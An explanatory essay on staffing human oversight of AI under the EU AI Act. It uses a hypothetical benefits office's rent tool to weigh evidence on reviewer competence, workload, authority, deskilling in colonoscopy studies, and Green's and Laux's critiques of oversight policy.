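Asking staff to confirm that they checked carefully adds little evidence. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed a hidden fault in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

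### A file of evidence for the rent tool

The table lists what a benefits office with twelve caseworkers might keep on file to show that it complies with Article 26(2) of the AI Act. The list is only an illustration. No regulator has approved it, and a court could require more or accept less.

| Requirement | Evidence on file | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence: understanding | Answers to five questions about this tool's score and summary | After any change to the model or threshold |
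| Competence: judgement | Errors caught and sound summaries rejected on a set of prepared files; results of planted errors | Yearly, and after a change of model |
| Competence: responsibility | Results for both versions of the payslip item; one escalation drill | Yearly |
| Training | Dates, and the practice files each person worked through | After each course |
| Authority | The written rule that caseworkers may set the score aside; a log of overrides that supervisors reversed | Twice a year |
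| Support | Claims per person per day; time spent on each review; whom to call about a puzzling score | Every three months |

If the examination takes half a day, the twelve caseworkers together spend six working days a year on it. Preparing the files takes longer, because somebody has to establish the right answers. Offices that use the same tool could share that work, though they would have to keep the files secret from their own staff. The supplier could help by providing summaries with known errors, but it should not be the only source, because it benefits when its customers' staff pass.

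*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software security, proposes similar measures of competence, namely how many planted faults reviewers catch without help and how the time they take compares with the time they have. Very short review times are a warning sign, but long ones prove less. Participants in the study of hidden program faults spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

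The file should include failures. Suppose two caseworkers failed the judgement part in March, stopped deciding flagged claims alone, practised, and passed in April. A record of this shows an inspector that the office acts on its test results. If everybody always passes, that suggests the test is too easy.

A smaller office with a less risky tool could reasonably keep only the written rule, the training dates and the results of a short test on a few prepared files. In every case, these records show that particular people could do the task on particular days. The office must still monitor the tool's results over many claims to find out whether oversight has reduced the harm.

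### Qualifications

Employers may hope to use an existing qualification as this evidence. In September 2026, the British education charity NCFE launched two Level 2 qualifications in AI for the workplace, roughly the level of the school exams that English pupils take at 16. They cover AI literacy, practical use, ethics and critical evaluation, according to Onrec's *Workers need to learn how to question AI, not just use it* (2026). The shorter one takes 60 hours of guided learning and the longer one 100, and NCFE's *Qualification Factsheet* (2026) says that anyone aged 14 or over can start without prior skills. The Department for Education's *List of Qualifications approved for funding* shows that another Level 2 award, in applying AI in business, has been eligible for public funding since October 2025.

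Such courses are clearly needed. Onrec cites official figures showing that 35% of British businesses with at least ten employees use AI, while only 11% say that more than half their staff have had any training in it.

The assessments also go beyond multiple-choice questions. In NCFE's *Sample Assessment Materials (SAMs) (holistic)* (2026), candidates work for a fictional outdoor activity centre, and their first task is to write a guide to AI for its staff. Someone who writes a good guide probably understands why AI outputs need checking. But the certificate does not show that she would find the wrong hours in a benefits file, or that she knows what the rent tool's score measures. An office could sensibly accept the certificate as evidence of general AI literacy and still give her its own test.

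### The missing test for people who supervise AI agents

Suppose the supplier replaces the rent tool with an agent that writes to employers for missing payslips, updates the claimant's record and schedules payments. The caseworker must now decide what the agent may do without asking, notice when new information has made its plan wrong, and stop it in time. If it has already changed the record, he has to know how to restore the earlier version. A test of whether he can catch errors in a finished summary measures few of these skills.

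Interviews with 17 experienced software developers give some idea of what overseeing an AI agent involves. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*).

No validated test seems to cover the whole job of oversight, though some instruments cover parts of it. Verí reviewed 24 publications and found no test that assesses one person on the full combination of setting permissions, replanning, recovering from a faulty state, reviewing independently and checking that the work is finished. His search was targeted, so he may have missed one. The companies that build the most advanced agents do not appear to have such a test either. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that outside testers have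 planted failures to see what the companies' automated monitors miss. They know of no comparable published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

The study of hidden program faults comes close to such a test, although the researchers did not design it to assess individuals. Participants fixed 28 of 71 faults. Those who were better at Python fixed more, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. If this holds elsewhere, an employer should look first at how well a person knows the job, and should not assume that experience with agents makes someone good at supervising them.

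Verí suggests building test scenarios in which one fact changes while the agent is working. The benefits office could have its agent schedule the warehouse worker's payment based on 11 hours a week, and then deliver the employer's letter. A good caseworker would stop the payment, correct the record and restart the calculation. The agent would report that it had cancelled the payment, and candidates would earn the last mark by opening the payment system to check.

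## When a competent overseer still cannot oversee

A caseworker can pass every test described so far and still let errors through at work. During the tests he has one file, enough time to read it and a working override button, but he may have none of these in his ordinary job.

### Authority that costs too much to use

Gaube and colleagues list two preconditions for intervening. The overseer must be able to act, which takes permission and willingness as well as skill, and the intervention must be feasible, which depends on its effort, its cost and how often it is needed. If the rent office requires a form and a supervisor's signature that takes two days before a caseworker can set a score aside, the caseworker has the authority to do so but will probably use it only in the worst cases.

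Organisations sometimes have good reasons to withhold authority. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, contrasts Airbus's "hard" automation, in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error, with Boeing's "soft" automation, which the pilot can override. Either design may be defensible, but a manufacturer that lets the system overrule the pilot cannot also count the pilot as the safeguard against that system's mistakes.

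Penalties can discourage overrides even when the overseer has real power to override the tool. A caseworker who handles 40 claims a day has twelve minutes for each. If each override takes him an extra twelve minutes, because he rereads the file and writes an explanation, then on a day with five overrides he closes 35 claims instead of 40. A manager who looks only at the total will rank him below a colleague who accepts every recommendation.

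Productivity targets that reward fast acceptance of an AI's output undermine oversight, according to Gaube and colleagues. Fear of being wrong also undermines it. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem less risky.

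McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that AI systems penalise the person the AI Act is meant to put in charge. She cites a news report that contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading. She attributes their use of AI to the volume of work, though pay or boredom could also explain it. Quotas and fear of blame very plausibly reduce overrides, but none of these sources measures by how much.

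### Four minutes for a ten-minute check

Suppose the office raises each caseworker's quota from 40 claims a day to 120 because the tool now does the reading. An eight-hour day without breaks or phone calls leaves four minutes for each claim. According to the office's own manual, checking a summary against the file takes ten minutes. Checking all 120 would take twenty hours, which is a full day's work for two and a half caseworkers.

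Beth, who caught 80% of the errors in her test and wrongly rejected 10% of the sound summaries, can check 48 claims properly and has to pass the other 72 unread. If 12 of the 120 summaries are wrong and she chooses at random which to check, she will see about five of the 12 and catch four. Her hit rate for the day is 32%. Her false-alarm rate also falls, to 4%, so her sensitivity (d′) over the whole day is about 1.3, compared with 2.1 in the test.

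She could instead take two minutes over every claim, which would fill half the day, and use the other half to give 30 of them eight more minutes each. If her quick look put nine of the 12 faulty summaries among those 30, she would catch about seven. That is better than four, but with enough time she would catch nine or ten. This estimate also assumes that errors are visible at a glance, and the error "20 hours a week" looked ordinary.

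More training would not solve this, because Beth already knows how to check a summary. The office could lower the quota to 48 or hire more people. It could also admit that nobody reviews the other 72 claims. Under the British regulator's draft criteria, the decisions on those claims would count as made without human involvement.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how people respond when they cannot check everything. Psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. They also liked picking tests that were easy and enjoyable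 to grade, which makes the job more bearable but doesn't make finding errors more likely. The researchers held only four workshops and wanted ideas for better software, so the study does not show how many errors people miss under time pressure.

Such pressure seems common in government. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, as saying that overseers often have to review many cases on a tight schedule.

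### Errors that never reach the reviewer

When there are too many outputs for people to read, an organisation can let a machine choose which ones people see. Laux describes how Meta appears to remove most offending posts automatically and sends a smaller number to human moderators. A moderator may judge every post in her queue correctly and still have no influence on the posts that never enter it.

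If the rent office sent its caseworkers only the summaries that the tool flagged as uncertain, they would never see the contracts that it misread without flagging. Adding a random sample of the other summaries would at least let the office estimate how many such errors there are.

Even a caseworker who reads everything cannot see some problems. Gaube and colleagues warn that signs of trouble may drift over time or emerge only in aggregate. Suppose the supplier updates the model and the share of wrong summaries rises from 2% to 4%. A caseworker who handled forty claims a day and caught every error would correct about eight a week instead of four, and could easily mistake the increase for a bad week. Across the office's twelve caseworkers, corrections would rise from about 48 a week to 96, which anyone counting them for the whole office would notice.

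### Agents that act faster than anyone can review

If the supplier's new agent changes a claimant's record every six seconds, it makes a hundred more changes in the ten minutes a caseworker needs to check one. Keeping up would take a hundred caseworkers, and the office could have them update the records themselves instead.

A stop button is of limited help because it can only prevent further changes. If the caseworker notices a fault after a quarter of an hour, the agent will already have made 150 changes. Gaube and colleagues add that when several agents work together, their interaction can produce behaviour that is hard to interpret, and that real-time oversight may then not be feasible.

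Laux argues that people can oversee a fully automated system only before it starts and after it has made a decision. In his example, somebody sets the probability of fraud above which a bank's system rejects card payments, and the system then applies that threshold without further human judgement. The rent office could similarly decide beforehand that its agent may request payslips freely, but must hold every payment for approval and keep the old version of each record. Staff could check a sample afterwards.

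Setting such limits well takes different skills from reading a summary, and the person who sets them may work for the supplier. Laux, writing about a draft of the AI Act, therefore wanted developers to take on some oversight duties where users could not effectively oversee a changing system.

### Losing the skill that oversight draws on

Time and authority are of little use to an overseer who no longer knows the work. A caseworker learns what matters in a sixty-page file by reading such files and deciding claims from them. Once the tool writes the summaries, he gets less of that practice, but he still needs the skill to notice what a summary has left out. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that better AI can weaken oversight because people hand over more of the work and lose some of their first-hand command of it. One of its examples is a lawyer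 who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to spot growths, then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after it.

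The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With AI, the rate was 25.3%, so the tool seemed to help only when compared with the doctors' reduced performance without it.

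The study was observational, and its main weakness is that workload rose between the two periods. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. If the doctors hurried, the study is evidence about the effects of time pressure, not about lost skill. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission. She also suspects that the two groups of patients still differed after the adjustment.

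The second group included more men, in whom doctors usually find more adenomas, which makes the fall in detection more striking. But detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, doubts that doctors with about 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

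A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the table can be compared within a row but not between the two studies.

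| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a final rate from roughly 23% to 31%. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

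Both findings may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. That is only moderately reassuring for the rent office, whose caseworkers are in the same position as the Polish doctors because it has no plan to take their tool away.

Other research on colonoscopy is thin and mixed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six people, reports better later results among doctors who had trained with AI. *Upskilling of Optical Diagnosis Performance Over Time with Computer Assisted Diagnosis Use* (Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors became better at judging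 by sight what kind of growth they had found, a task in which the tool's immediate answer may work as feedback. Trials with trainees do not settle whether AI builds or erodes skill because, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled such trials, none of them tested the trainees later without AI.

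All these studies measured how well doctors did the job, with or without a tool, but not how well doctors caught the tool's mistakes, which an overseer has to do.

### Remedies for skill loss

The usual proposal for preserving skill is regular work without the tool. The World Economic Forum article compares this to pilots who must regularly fly without autopilot, and recommends that employers require it instead of relying on individuals' good intentions. However, at the Polish centres, nearly half of the examinations after AI was introduced took place without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If the doctors did lose skill, frequent unaided work did not prevent it.

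Rotation would move caseworkers between handling claims with the tool and handling them without it, or between reviewing and deciding. Laux recommends rotation for a different purpose, to stop auditors from growing too close to the companies they audit, and warns that it can keep people from gaining experience.

Retesting can reveal a decline in performance but not prevent it, and it takes more test material than an employer might expect. Suppose Beth's true hit rate falls from 80% to 60% in a year. The office would need about 80 known errors in each of the two tests to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline. With 20 errors in each, a drop from 16 caught to 12 could be bad luck.

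No trial appears to have tested any of these remedies against skill loss from AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists about the risk and how to reduce it, but a survey can show only which remedies doctors favour. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person would work under both conditions in random order. An office could run a simpler trial by having half its caseworkers decide claims without the tool one day a week, with feedback, and testing everyone on the same prepared files after six months.

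### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green thinks better working conditions would not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight they require. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to recognise when it is wrong. Green doubts that training can solve this, because research has found that automation bias persists in trained people.

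On his account, such policies can do harm as well as fail, because they make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer every objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. A town council might reject a fraud score that decided claims by itself, but approve the same score if a caseworker would review each claim. The agency and the supplier then have less reason to fix the tool, and the caseworker gets the blame.

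Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. Laux cites a 2021 experiment by Naomi Aoki which suggests that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. However, the experiment does not show that this trust leads agencies to buy worse tools.

Green would make institutions responsible for oversight before they use a tool. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. Without such evidence, it would have to run experiments with people and the algorithm together. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. The rent office would have to test its caseworkers at 120 claims a day, and if they caught 32% of the errors, it would have to report that rate before the council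 voted.

This is a good rule for errors that people can count. Laux supports it on that condition, but he points out that an agency can show that oversight protects fundamental rights only if people agree on what a good outcome is. He adds that a written justification could create an illusion of certainty. Green's claim that people cannot perform the task is also too broad for cases like the warehouse worker's. The caseworker did not need to predict better than the tool to take account of a letter the tool had never received.

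### Laux's institutions built on distrust

Human oversight already rests on distrust of the AI. Laux wants to extend that distrust to the overseers, who may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for example through elections and independent courts. Laux uses this idea to derive six principles for oversight, mainly in public bodies.

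| Principle | What it could mean in the rent office | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The office publishes evidence that its caseworkers catch errors at the real quota | Hard to provide for fairness |
| Periodic mandates | The outside auditor changes every few years | Each new auditor has to learn the tool |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide disputed claims | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
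| Limited powers | A second auditor can check the first | The second may know less |
| Legal accountability | A claimant can appeal and challenge poor oversight | She needs to know how the oversight worked |
| Transparency | The office tells claimants whether a person read the file | The information has to make sense to them |

Laux expects every principle to improve incentives wherever it applies. He is less sure that the principles will improve competence, which rotation could even reduce. He also doubts that the AI Act's rule of two reviewers for biometric matches can improve competence much, because pooling judgements requires at least three people.

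The scheme is based on political theory, and Laux has not tested it. Several of the principles also take time. Three people who each spend ten minutes on a claim use half an hour of staff time, so an office that allows four minutes per claim could do this only for a few claims, such as those it is about to refuse. But the approach has an advantage over better training, because it does not depend on every caseworker being diligent.

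### Competence as one layer among several

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily and may sometimes be impossible, but they still value it as one layer of risk management, alongside measures such as better models and legal rules. On this view, a competence requirement is worth having even if it prevents only some of the harm. Overseers also need competence to benefit from lower quotas and real authority, since six more minutes will not help a caseworker who cannot recognise an error.

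The reply works only if adding the human layer does not weaken the other layers. Suppose the office would insist on a tool that gets 5% of summaries wrong if nobody reviewed them, but accepts one that gets 10% wrong because Beth will review them. If she catches 80% of the errors, 2% of summaries are still wrong after her review, and the office was right to rely on her. If the quota means she catches only 32%, 6.8% are still wrong, and claimants would have been better off with the 5% tool and no reviewer. In this example, Beth has to catch more than half the errors for claimants to benefit, even before counting the sound summaries she rejects.

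Two kinds of evidence would therefore help to decide between Green and his critics. The first is how often competent people catch errors under real conditions. An office could plant errors in claims, randomly assign caseworkers to spend either four or ten minutes on each claim, and compare how many errors were caught by those who had passed a competence test and those who had not. If those who had passed caught many more errors at ten minutes but hardly any more at four, the competence requirement would be sound and the quota would be the problem. If they caught few more even at ten minutes, Green's pessimism would look justified.

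The other question is whether promising a human reviewer makes agencies less demanding about a tool's accuracy. Researchers could show procurement officials the same tool, tell half of them that a trained person will review every output, and ask them all what error rate they would accept. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

The AI Act's timetable may also provide a comparison. From December 2027, public offices that introduce new high-risk tools must assign competent overseers, while offices with older, unchanged tools have until August 2030. Researchers could re-examine random samples of decisions from both groups to see which let more errors reach claimants. Older tools may do worse for reasons unrelated to oversight, so researchers would also need samples from before December 2027, which offices would have to start keeping now.
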